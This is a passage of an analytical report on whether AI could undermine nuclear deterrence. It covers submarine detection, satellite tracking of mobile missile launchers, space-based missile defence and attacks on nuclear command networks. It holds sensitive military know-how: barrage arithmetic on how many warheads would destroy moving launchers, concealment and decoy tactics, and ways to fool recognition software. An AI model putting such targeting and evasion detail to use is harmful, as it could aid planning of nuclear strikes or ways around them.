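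Claims about the Chinese network need particular caution. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim such a system cuts enemy submarines' survivability to 5%. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, who point out that this would require many connected layers of sensors and probably a lot of data on the target submarines' sounds. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Horowitz (2026) called his conclusions tentative because little public information exists. A network in the western Pacific would in any case threaten American attack submarines operating near China more than missile submarines, which can patrol far away.

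**Radar and wakes.** Radar satellites cannot penetrate the water, but they work day and night and through cloud, and they might detect the traces that a wake leaves on the surface. In Chinese simulations cited by Stefanick, this worked in the right conditions, but the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Satellites would also have to pass over frequently, because in three hours a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 2,300 square kilometres.

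A satellite could shine a green or blue laser into the upper ocean to detect reflections from a submarine's hull. From Stefanick's figures, a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times on each pass. At 1 joule a pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser. This would search a strip only about 10 metres wide, and a 10-kilometre strip would take about 2 megawatts on the same assumptions. Clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to 80% of the time, would interrupt tracking, and any object of about the right size would set off a false alarm.

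**Magnetic sensors.** *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that quantum sensors could remove submarines' advantage in stealth. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) says one kind of magnetic sensor is expected to detect submarines 6 kilometres away, but notes that sonar can reach further. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it at 6 kilometres instead of 1 takes a sensor more than 200 times as sensitive. Such a sensor would also respond to weaker magnetic decoys.

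An underwater drone that could follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol would make searching unnecessary. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* advises the American military to assume this will happen eventually, though it concedes that drones still need better power supplies and sonar. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a drone with an advanced hydrogen power system, which could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. It would run for about twelve days, while a missile submarine can stay out for months. A diesel drone would last longer but be easy to hear, and a quiet nuclear one would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

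Drones could take turns following a submarine, each signalling the next to take over. Since the submarine's route is not known in advance, a replacement would have to be within signalling range everywhere. Assuming drones can signal over 10 kilometres, Stefanick calculates that a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 of them on station, and many more in transit or under repair. Signals that carried that far would also be loud enough for the submarine to hear. If quieter signals carried only 1 kilometre, the number on station would rise to 10 million. AI-assisted engineering might make drones much cheaper, but it would not change how far sound travels through water.

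Cost is also a problem for now. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that cheap drones are small, which limits their power and the range of their sensors. America's large Orca drone is about five years late, according to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). Drones would be more useful near ports and in narrow straits, where a few sensors can cover every route.

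### Three fleets in different waters

How much this matters depends on where a submarine has to sail. The table is based mostly on Stefanick's evidence, and the noise comparisons are rough because navies keep their measurements secret.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probably the quietest in the world | Newest class may be close to American levels | Probably the loudest, but improving |
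| Patrol area | Tens of millions of square kilometres | About 3 million | About 3 million |
| Route to the open ocean | Direct | Direct from Kamchatka; past Norwegian sensors from the Arctic to the Atlantic | Through straits that the United States and Japan monitor |
| Main protection | Quietness and distance | Defended home seas | Defended home seas |

The Miyako Strait, a chokepoint between Japanese islands north-east of Taiwan, is about 250 kilometres wide. A Chinese naval study estimated that a large American seabed array there could pick up the sound of a slow submarine from between 5 and 63 kilometres away, depending on the method and the conditions. Covering the strait's width could therefore take between 2 and 25 arrays. A fast submarine would be audible at 50 kilometres or more.

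China has less need to run this risk than it once did. Its newest submarine-launched missile has a range of 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres and can reach part of the continental United States from home waters, where Chinese aircraft, ships and coastal radars can threaten anyone searching for the submarines. Russia protects its submarines similarly in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Both countries are placing more sensors in these defended waters, which are called bastions.

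An attack submarine searching for a missile submarine in a bastion can itself be found by the defender. Suppose the attack submarine would take an average of 60 days to find its target, and the defender's sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the attack submarine. The defender then has a three-in-four chance of succeeding first. More seabed sensors improve the defender's odds. If the attack submarine does find its target and starts to follow it, the missile submarine can lead its pursuer past sensors placed to detect it, a practice Cold War analysts called "delousing".

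Defenders can also use decoys to slow a search. Russia is developing Surrogat, an underwater drone meant to imitate a submarine over 1,400 kilometres, though outsiders cannot tell whether it works reliably. In shallow water, a loudspeaker playing a recording can pass for a submarine because the water strips out the high frequencies that would expose it. If a hunter meets one decoy for every hour of searching and needs two hours to rule each one out, its search will take three times as long. Defenders can also jam sonar, cut the cables that connect sensors, or lay mines that they control from shore. Generative AI could make the fake sounds more convincing, although Stefanick expects an improvement on existing decoys, but not a revolutionary one.

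He concludes that new technology will do more to protect missile submarines than to find them, and that all three fleets should remain reliable for at least 20 years. The argument is strongest for the United States, whose submarines are quiet and have plenty of room to hide. For Russia and China, it depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States commits to hunting their missile submarines. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would also need its attack submarines to sink ships and protect its aircraft carriers. Some of them might still come across Chinese missile submarines by accident while fighting in the same waters.

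China's fleet is most exposed before a war begins. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most submarines would be in port during a surprise peacetime attack, leaving only a few at sea to locate. The Pentagon believes China keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol nearly all the time. If only one of its six is out, an attacker would have to follow only that one, probably from a known base on Hainan Island. Attack submarines could attempt this without a breakthrough in AI. China could make it much harder by sending more submarines to sea at the first sign of a crisis.

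## Whether AI can find mobile land-based missiles

A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine because it is a large vehicle that travels on roads. AI can help an attacker recognise launchers in satellite images, but the attacker would also have to follow all of them for days and hit them before they moved. Published models suggest that China and Russia can prevent this with fairly cheap countermeasures if their launchers leave their bases in time.

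The question hardly affects the United States, which once considered putting intercontinental missiles on trains but never did. It matters much more to China and Russia, which rely heavily on mobile launchers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that all three powers are sharply increasing investment in finding mobile missiles.

### From the garrison to the strike

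In peacetime most launchers sit in garrisons at known locations, and Pimpale points out that a surprise attack could destroy them there without any tracking. In a crisis they would disperse onto roads and into shelters. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even if satellites spotted only the preparations to disperse, an attacker who believed war was imminent might strike before the launchers left. Spotting those preparations is much easier for machine learning than tracking launchers, since the software only has to watch a few known sites for unusual activity.

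In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes loaded, close to the limits for ordinary Chinese roads. He suspects that China gave up some range and explosive power to make the missile small enough for those roads. He advised moving a few launchers occasionally in peacetime, without warheads and under cloud cover, and hiding them at new sites.

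However, a launcher rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that a launcher needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew. The guards and crews have to communicate, and an attacker can listen to them or follow their vehicles, for instance through hacked security cameras.

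To destroy a launcher, an attacker must detect an object, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon and hit it. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the attack succeeds only 77% of the time. To have a good chance of destroying all 100 launchers in a force of that size, an attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, so each step would have to work about 99.98% of the time.

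### The search for Scuds in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, missiles with conventional warheads, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. Aircraft from the American-led coalition hunted the launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, took Iraq's success in hiding launchers as a warning. He argued that it could no longer be assumed that countries didn't know when reconnaissance satellites passed overhead, and that tracking the satellites would help them hide things.

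The coalition had advantages that an attacker would lack against China or Russia. Its aircraft could fly over Iraq, while Chinese and Russian air defences would force an attacker to rely mostly on satellites. It could try again the next day, whereas a disarming first strike has to succeed at once. Its task was harder in one respect, because its pilots had to locate a launcher precisely enough to bomb it, while a nuclear warhead can miss by a couple of kilometres and still destroy the vehicle.

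Sensors have changed the most since then. Canada's first radar satellite, launched in 1995, cost about $840 million in 2022 prices and could show details as small as 8 metres. Fetter and Sankaran compare it with satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE, which cost $5–10 million each and show details as small as 25 centimetres. The main reason to use AI is that such satellites produce far more images than people can examine.

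### What the software can recognise

Ordinary cameras on satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. Its imaging mode produces detailed pictures of stationary objects, while its moving-target mode detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of the waves they reflect.

Machine learning can sort both kinds of data and combine them with intercepted radio signals, which a group of satellites can trace to their source by triangulation. It could also learn movement patterns, such as which roads a unit prefers or which vehicles leave a base before the launchers do. Horowitz describes the concern that software could combine this information quickly enough to track launchers almost in real time. The Pentagon has funded research on software that searches satellite images for signs that North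 Korea is preparing to launch a missile.

Launchers are so rare that even an accurate program can produce mostly false reports. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among 500,000 lorries of similar size. A program that correctly flags 99% of the launchers, but also wrongly flags one lorry in a thousand, will report 99 launchers and 500 lorries. As with submarines, checking these reports against an independent source, such as radio intercepts, could remove most of the false ones, but the defender can counter that source too. Fetter and Sankaran think a country could fairly cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one, and that generative AI could make their signals hard to tell from genuine ones.

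In a US Air Force experiment, developers reportedly trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was correct about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90%. An attacker who used it to list 100 suspected launchers would have believed that about 90 entries were correct when only about 25 were.

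Image recognition has improved much since that test, which became public in 2021, and more varied training images might have prevented this particular failure. Deliberate deception is harder to train against. Researchers have found that tiny changes to an image can make a program misclassify it, and that changes designed for one program often work on others. A defender could therefore test paint schemes or covers on its own software without seeing the attacker's. Most of these demonstrations use digital images, but some have worked on real objects, such as road signs.

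### Revisit time and the published models

The American company Planet has 21 camera satellites that can photograph a given place about six times a day, so the revisit time, or the interval between pictures, is about four hours. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could end up 160 km away. Planet hopes to reach 30 pictures a day, which would cut the distance to 32 km.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so launchers can hide whenever one is overhead and move between passes. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* argues that earlier studies underrated this tactic. If a launcher moves unseen during one gap, the attacker loses track of it for as long as it can hide, and an attacker who wants to strike the whole force at once must keep track of every launcher for days or even weeks. Pimpale estimates that radar satellites now pass over a given region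 about every 30 minutes, which still gives a launcher enough time to move 20 km.

Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear engineer, has produced the most detailed public models of the contest between mobile missile launchers and the forces trying to find them. For his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, he designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how often they would detect launchers. He also modelled how an attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location grows, and how many warheads it would take to cover everywhere the launcher might be. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites, depending on conditions, and a system costing a few hundred billion dollars. He judged that the defender could defeat even this system with countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

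A later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023), attributes much of the alarm to an unstated assumption that crews will operate their launchers badly. It concludes that simple operational changes make the launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable in the near future.

The number of satellites needed rises quickly with coverage and resolution. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, which found that 21 large radar satellites could image a given area only 20–40% of the time at a resolution of 1 metre. Raising this to 75% would take 88 satellites, or 300 at a resolution of 10 centimetres. At about $1 billion for each extra satellite, this looked prohibitively expensive.

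Cost is now a less reliable obstacle. Small commercial radars survey about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large ones in the 2007 study, so about 2,100 of them would match 21 large ones. At $5–10 million each, they would cost roughly $10–20 billion to build, compared with $33–46 billion to design and build the large ones. Launching them at recent prices per kilogram would add less than $1 billion. These figures exclude the cost of running the system and processing its data, but they suggest that a rich country could afford far better coverage than MacDonald's total implies. Pimpale thinks that continuous coverage is possible today without AI, and expects the first launches of an American constellation for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. If continuous coverage is possible, whether the launchers would survive depends mainly on countermeasures.

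### How far a launcher can get

Finding a mobile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can move before the attacker's warheads arrive. Suppose the launcher was last seen 30 minutes before the warheads explode and can move at up to 40 km/h. It may then be anywhere within 20 km of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square km. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes reduces the area to about 140 square km, a ninth of the original, because the area is π(vt)², where v is the launcher's maximum speed and t is the delay.

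Li uses a lethal radius of 2.875 km, taken from American war planning, for a 100-kiloton warhead against a typical mobile missile. Allowing for overlap between the lethal circles, each warhead covers about 16.5 square km of open ground, or 5.75 km of road. When Li wrote, China had an average of 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre of territory. The table applies his method to a launcher moving at 40 km/h.

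| Time from last sighting to explosion | Area, square km | Warheads to cover the whole area | Warheads to cover roads at average density | Warheads if there is only one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 14 minutes | 274 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 | 76 | 37 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 | 304 | 149 | 14 |

The delay includes the missile's flight time, which limits what better tracking can achieve. Li estimates that a submarine-launched missile takes 14 minutes to travel 4,000 km, so even an attacker who knew a launcher's exact position when the missile was fired would need about eight warheads to destroy it if it were driving on average roads. A submarine closer to the coast could save a few minutes. The attacker could also send updated locations to missiles in flight, but Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States has never given its nuclear missiles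 this ability, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. U.S. ballistic missile warheads also cannot steer after they separate, about ten minutes after launch.

Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers and found that several hundred warheads would probably destroy them all if the United States knew where they were. Movement alone could not protect them, so they had to hide. But China now has 132 launchers. At a delay of 14 minutes, covering the average roads around all of them would take about 1,070 warheads, more than the roughly 970 deployed on American submarines. At 30 minutes it would take about 4,900, more than the whole American stockpile. The United States would also need warheads for China's silos.

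These totals assume that the launchers are moving when the attacker fires, or start moving at once. If a launcher is parked and its crew gets no warning, one or two warheads may be enough to destroy it. If software showed that a launcher nearly always used certain roads, the attacker could also save warheads by aiming only at those roads, but any crew that took a different road would survive.

Mountains can make mobile missiles easier or harder to find. Li gives a speed limit of 20 km/h for minor roads in uneven country, half the limit in flat areas, and halving a launcher's speed cuts the search area to a quarter. But hills also block radar, and if this doubles the time between sightings, the search area returns to its original size.

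### What concealment costs

Roadside buildings and trees give launchers some protection at no cost. Li calculated that a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher on a road beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. He also proposed covering the launcher with a flat-sided box that reflects radar away from the satellite. For the American radar system then under discussion, cutting the launcher's reflection to a fifth would have raised the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to a fiftieth would have raised it to 200. Li called such numbers too costly. They seem less extravagant now that SpaceX operates thousands of satellites, but those are for communications, and radar satellites need much more power.

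**Netting and tunnels.** A fine metal mesh over a road blocks radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. An opaque fabric on top would also block cameras. Pimpale thinks a state could build such tunnels over a few hundred miles of remote government road within months. The attacker might respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, though nobody has built one sensitive enough. The defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels or run the launchers on electricity, at much greater expense.

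A more basic weakness of netting is that it shows the attacker where to aim. By Li's figures, an attacker could cover 500 km of netted road with only about 87 warheads, however many launchers were inside. The network would need to be about 5,750 km long to require 1,000 warheads. Nets therefore protect best when they are widely scattered, or when many launchers stay outside them.

Decoys multiply the number of targets, but convincing ones need crews and escorts that behave like those of real launchers. It may be cheaper to make the launcher look like something common. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to an ordinary articulated lorry. The loaded vehicle would have weighed about the same as a commercial one, and Fetter and Sankaran think nothing in a satellite image could have distinguished it from the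 hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. This disguise works only for missiles small enough to fit inside the vehicle, and the guards would have to be disguised as well.

**Faster movement.** The number of warheads needed to cover the area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of its speed. Li estimates that at 90 km/h, an attacker with a 14-minute delay would need 40 to 80 warheads per launcher, though he considers that speed technically difficult. But driving fast also makes a launcher easier for moving-target radar to detect. The radar Li studied loses a vehicle that is moving towards or away from it at less than 2.4 km/h. He estimates that a launcher driving straight across the radar's line of sight at 20 km/h could disappear from the radar for up to 100 seconds. A launcher also disappears briefly almost every time it turns, and at a busy junction the software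 may then follow the wrong lorry.

Jamming is another low-cost option, since the defender only has to drown out a faint radar echo. But a jammer reveals its position, so the defender would have to spread many jammers across areas without launchers. Attacking the satellites is less promising. Destroying a few large ones might once have blinded the attacker, but a constellation of hundreds would keep working after losing some, and the attacker could launch dozens of replacements on one rocket. An attack on satellites during a crisis might also convince the other side that war had begun.

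A defender could try to tamper with the images an attacker uses to train its software, but this would probably require access to secret systems. The defender can get a similar effect by controlling what the satellites record. If launchers always exercise in peacetime with the same covers and escorts, the software will learn to look for those, and the crews can change them in wartime. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never rehearse its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, which would leave the attacker unsure how well its software would work.

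Most of these measures are cheap compared with the satellites they are meant to defeat, but they take time to prepare. Pimpale considers a secretly built tracking system the greatest danger, because the attacker could strike before the defender responded. China and Russia could reduce this danger by keeping more launchers away from their garrisons in peacetime, but if those launchers carried nuclear warheads, the risk of an accident or unauthorised launch would rise.

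## Missile defence and attacks on command networks

An attacker that fails to destroy some submarines and mobile launchers can still try to shoot down the missiles they fire, or keep the order to fire from reaching them. AI can speed up the calculations in missile defence, but the harder problems are decoys and the small number of interceptors that can reach a missile in time. AI's effect on attacks against command networks is less certain because states keep the networks' designs secret. Delaying a retaliatory order would probably be easier than blocking it permanently, and a delay threatens silos far more than submarines.

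### From launch to interception

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for about 20 more, and re-enters the atmosphere in the last minute or so. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, describes how American defences respond. The satellites and radars that warn of an attack also track the missile. The defence must then tell warheads from decoys and debris, a step called discrimination, before it can guide an interceptor into each warhead.

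| Step | What AI can improve | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognising a launch sooner, with fewer false alarms | How soon the missile comes into a sensor's view |
| Tracking | Merging data from many sensors on many objects | Radar range and the curve of the earth |
| Discrimination | Spotting small differences in heat, motion and radar echo | Missing data on the opponent's decoys |
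| Interception | Assigning interceptors to targets within seconds | The speed, reliability and number of interceptors |

Telling warheads from decoys is hard because space has no air to slow light objects down, so a decoy balloon travels beside a warhead on the same path. Frederick Lamb, a physicist, and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists led the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). In a shorter paper, *Golden Dome* (2025), they call the decoy problem unsolved and say the Pentagon has made little progress on it.

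Machine learning might detect differences between warheads and decoys that older methods miss. A warhead is much heavier than a balloon, for example, so it cools more slowly and may wobble differently. But a classifier needs examples to train on, and the opponent decides which decoys to show in its flight tests. The opponent can also hide the warhead inside a balloon to make it look like a decoy, and the classifier's training data may include nothing similar.

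Progress in detecting one kind of deception does not improve detection of others. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) reviews many programs that use machine learning to recognise false targets created by electronic signals. Several radars working together can do this better than one, because a false target can appear at the same distance from each of them, which a real object would not. Comparing distances does not expose a decoy balloon, because the balloon is a real object.

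Hardware also limits the data available to the software. According to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), the United States saved money on a radar in Alaska, built specifically for discrimination, by choosing a frequency band with about a third of the range resolution of the alternative. If the better band could separate points 20 centimetres apart, the chosen band could separate points 60 centimetres apart and would divide a 2-metre warhead into about three segments instead of ten.

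Small error rates matter when there are many warheads. Lamb and Grego (2026) note in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If software recognised 95% of them, the defence would let about five through, even if its interceptors never missed. Engineers could set the software to treat more of the doubtful objects as warheads, but the defence would then waste interceptors on decoys.

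The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each target would raise the chance of a hit to about 96%, provided that the misses are independent, but would use up the whole stock on 11 targets. A single missile could present that many by releasing one warhead and ten convincing decoys. Perfectly distinguishing the warhead from the decoys would save 40 of the 44 interceptors, so this is the step where AI could help most, if it had the necessary data.

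More interceptors would help too, but they take time to build. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports that motor problems delayed the next American model by 18 months. AI may help engineers design a motor, but they still have to build and test-fire it.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place

A defence could avoid most decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The interceptor has to start close by, so it would need to be in orbit to stop launches from deep inside China or Russia. Lamb and Grego estimate that it would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach the missile.

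A satellite-based interceptor that had 150 seconds and averaged 5 km a second could reach a missile up to 750 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 1.8 million square km, or 0.35% of the earth's surface. If the satellites were spread evenly, about one in 290 would be within reach of a given launch site at any moment. The others would be over oceans and other continents, because a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one place. Keeping 20 within reach would take about 5,800 satellites.

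A more detailed calculation gives a similar answer. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, estimated that a national missile defence would need 7,800 orbiting interceptors to engage ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. If each missile needs two shots, about one interceptor in 390 is useful at any moment.

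AI could somewhat reduce the number of interceptors needed by speeding up the decision to fire. In the example above, saving 20 seconds would extend each interceptor's reach to 850 km and cut the constellation from about 5,800 interceptors to about 4,500. But an opponent can cancel the gain by building missiles that burn faster. If the time available fell from 150 seconds to 90, the constellation would have to grow to about 16,000.

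The American Physical Society's estimates have the same sensitivity. The society's study found that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take at least 1,600 interceptors, or about 400 per missile. Stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles, which burn for only about three minutes, would take about 40,000, or 4,000 per missile, though these would also protect more of the United States. The estimate of 1,600 assumes that the system fires automatically without verifying the threat. Much of the time AI could save would therefore come from removing a human check, and an opponent could exploit this by launching cheap rockets to draw interceptors out of orbit.

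At the CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, engaging all 132 of China's mobile intercontinental missiles at once would take about 100,000 satellites. If a first strike had already destroyed 122 of the missiles, 7,800 satellites would be enough to engage the remaining ten. The surviving missiles might also be fired at different times if the strike had damaged their communications. This would help the defence, because a satellite crosses the 1,500-km circle in about three and a half minutes and others then take its place. A constellation that could engage at most ten missiles launched together might be able to engage twenty launched over half an hour.

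The defence would still have to stop missiles fired from submarines and any others launched before the strike arrived. The attacked state could also shoot down a few satellites to open a gap in the defence, or have its surviving crews fire at a time agreed in advance. The CBO expects Russia or China could overwhelm the system it studied with their current forces in a large attack, but it did not examine what would happen after a first strike.

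### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from all adversaries, including China and Russia. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has an official cost of $185 billion, and the Pentagon aims for a first working capability by summer 2028 and completion in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

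The two figures are not directly comparable. The official figure covers ten years and a design that the Pentagon has not published, so the CBO had to use its own design. Interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of the CBO's total. Defense One (2026) reports that the cost would drop to $448 billion without them, and that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, will not put them into production unless they are affordable.

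Most of the cost of the satellites comes from replacing them. At an altitude of 300 to 500 km, air drag brings a satellite down in about five years. The CBO's constellation would need nearly 1,600 new satellites a year at $22 million each, or about $35 billion annually. Launches account for less than 5% of the total, so cheaper rockets would save little compared with cheaper satellites. Pimpale thinks AI could make a constellation of about 100,000 satellites affordable.

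The Golden Dome programme is still at an early stage. Twelve companies passed ground tests of components for orbiting interceptors in the summer of 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first large tests of the wider system focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). AI can help most with this part of the system, but success there is little evidence that an interceptor can pick out a warhead.

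Funding is also uncertain. In mid-November Golden Dome's deputy director said she was not concerned about the temporary funding law then in force. A week later the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for the programme in the next temporary funding law and warned that it could not otherwise continue production, according to *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026).

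Grego objects to the aim as well as the price. She and Lamb point out that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without showing that the systems can stop a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They see no prospect of defeating a major Chinese or Russian strike in the foreseeable future. They also reject comparisons with Israel, where defences stopped 70–80% of Iran's medium-range missiles in 2024, because those missiles were slower and carried conventional explosives, so the ones that got through did limited damage.

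In a 2026 talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Grego argued that turning existing defences against the Chinese and Russian arsenals would also encourage an arms race. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues for a wider defence, partly because North Korea is building more intercontinental missiles.

Lamb and Grego's case is strongest when applied to a full-scale attack. They note that some experts want a smaller system, and one proposed use for it is to stop "a ragged retaliation", the weak response of a state whose forces have already suffered a first strike. This use worries Chinese and Russian planners most. Stopping a ragged retaliation is easier than stopping a full attack, but a single missile may still carry five to ten warheads, along with decoys.

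Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage of Golden Dome would concentrate on attacks by smaller states and on "decapitation", a surprise strike on national leaders. Protecting American leaders would strengthen the United States' ability to retaliate, which would make a first strike against it less attractive. However, interceptors that can protect Washington from a few missiles in a surprise attack can also protect it from a few launched in retaliation for an American first strike, so China and Russia may not be reassured.

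### Cutting weapons off from their orders

An attacker could try to break any part of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) chain, from the sensors that detect an attack to the links that carry launch orders to crews. Headquarters and the large radio stations that transmit to submarines are at fixed sites, and satellites follow predictable orbits. An attacker could also jam radio signals, cut cables or corrupt data.

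Mobile command posts on land are a tracking problem like mobile launchers, and AI could look for them in much the same way, through their escorts and radio traffic. Airborne posts are easier to see but much harder to hit. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h moves 20 times as fast as a launcher on a road, so after any given delay it could be anywhere in an area 400 times as large. On a runway it is as exposed as a parked bomber, so the United States kept a command aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990.

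Pimpale's argument is mainly about time. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while he thinks leaders would need more than 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. A strike on the leadership, a cyberattack, or an attack staged to look as if it came from a third country could delay the order further. The delay would be disastrous for silo missiles that survive only if they launch before the warheads land. It would matter much less to a submarine crew, who could still fire even if the order took a day to arrive. Mobile launchers fall in between, since the attacker could keep hunting them.

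A cyberattack might also help find the weapons. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that AI could help an attacker hack into the systems a state uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. Submarines on patrol mostly listen and seldom transmit, so headquarters may know only roughly where they are, but even a rough location would narrow the search. In Stefanick's example, ten hunters needed 63 days to sweep a patrol area once. If stolen orders cut the area to a tenth, the sweep would take about six days.

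A decapitation strike may kill the only people who could order the surviving crews to stop. An attacker hoping to limit damage to its own cities would then have nobody to negotiate with, and commanders who had lost contact with their leaders might assume the worst.

### What AI's hacking skills imply for isolated networks

By 2026 the leading AI models could find and exploit flaws in ordinary software with little human help. This ability is most useful against systems that attackers can reach through the internet and whose software they can study. States keep the core parts of their nuclear command networks off the internet and run secret software on specialised equipment, so an AI model cannot probe these parts over the internet and has little to practise on.

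Isolating a network from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Spies, suppliers and maintenance equipment can carry malicious software into an isolated network. If an attacker stole the network's code, AI could search it for flaws much faster than people can.

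But Stuxnet could work undetected over months. An attack meant to prevent retaliation has to succeed within minutes, during the missile strike, perhaps years after the attacker planted the software. Any repair or update in between might remove it. Success against commercial networks is therefore good evidence that AI can make intrusion cheaper and more common, but weak evidence that anyone could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation this way.

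Redundancy makes that harder still. If a state has k independent ways to send an order and the attacker blocks each with probability b, the chance that the order gets through is

1 − b^k

With five channels and b = 0.9, the order gets through about 41% of the time. Few attackers would risk their cities on a 59% chance of blocking it. But as with launchers, the channels may share a weakness. If all five use the same encryption device and the attacker has an even chance of disabling it, the order gets through only about 20% of the time. AI is most dangerous when used to find such shared flaws, which the owner may have overlooked.

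Command networks can fail, but a backup link can preserve the ability to launch. In 2010, a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming cut launch officers off from 50 American missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft, which used a separate radio link.

The defender can also use AI to search its own software for flaws before an attacker obtains a copy, and to watch its networks for unusual activity. Repairs may be slow, however, because engineers have to test every change to a nuclear system thoroughly. Replacing old equipment with modern networked software could also introduce new flaws.

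### Bunkers and orders prepared in advance

Deep bunkers protect communications less well than they protect the people who give orders, because antennas and cables have to come to the surface. A state can install spare antennas, bury cables along several routes and keep aircraft ready to take over.

A state can also arrange for retaliation that needs no new order. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The British prime minister's sealed letters of last resort serve a similar purpose, and British submarine crews need no code from outside to fire. An attacker cannot block or delay an instruction that is already on board. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system addressed the same problem.

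Such arrangements make an attack on communications largely ineffective, but they give more people, or machines, the power to start a nuclear war. A crew that had lost contact because of a technical fault would have to decide whether its country still existed. AI may increase this danger even if it never disables a command network, because a government that fears a cyberattack has a reason to delegate launch authority earlier in a crisis.

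### Warning systems that serve two kinds of war

Many command and warning systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. In 1991 the satellites that the United States had built to detect Soviet missile launches also gave warning of Iraqi Scuds. In a war over Taiwan, such American satellites could help defend ships and bases against conventional missiles, so China would have an ordinary military reason to interfere with them. The United States might see the same interference as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike.

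Suppose that during such a war a leader puts the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 10%. An enemy preparing one would interfere with the warning system 90% of the time, while an enemy fighting only a conventional war would do so 30% of the time. If the leader then discovers an intrusion, the chance of a nuclear attack should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

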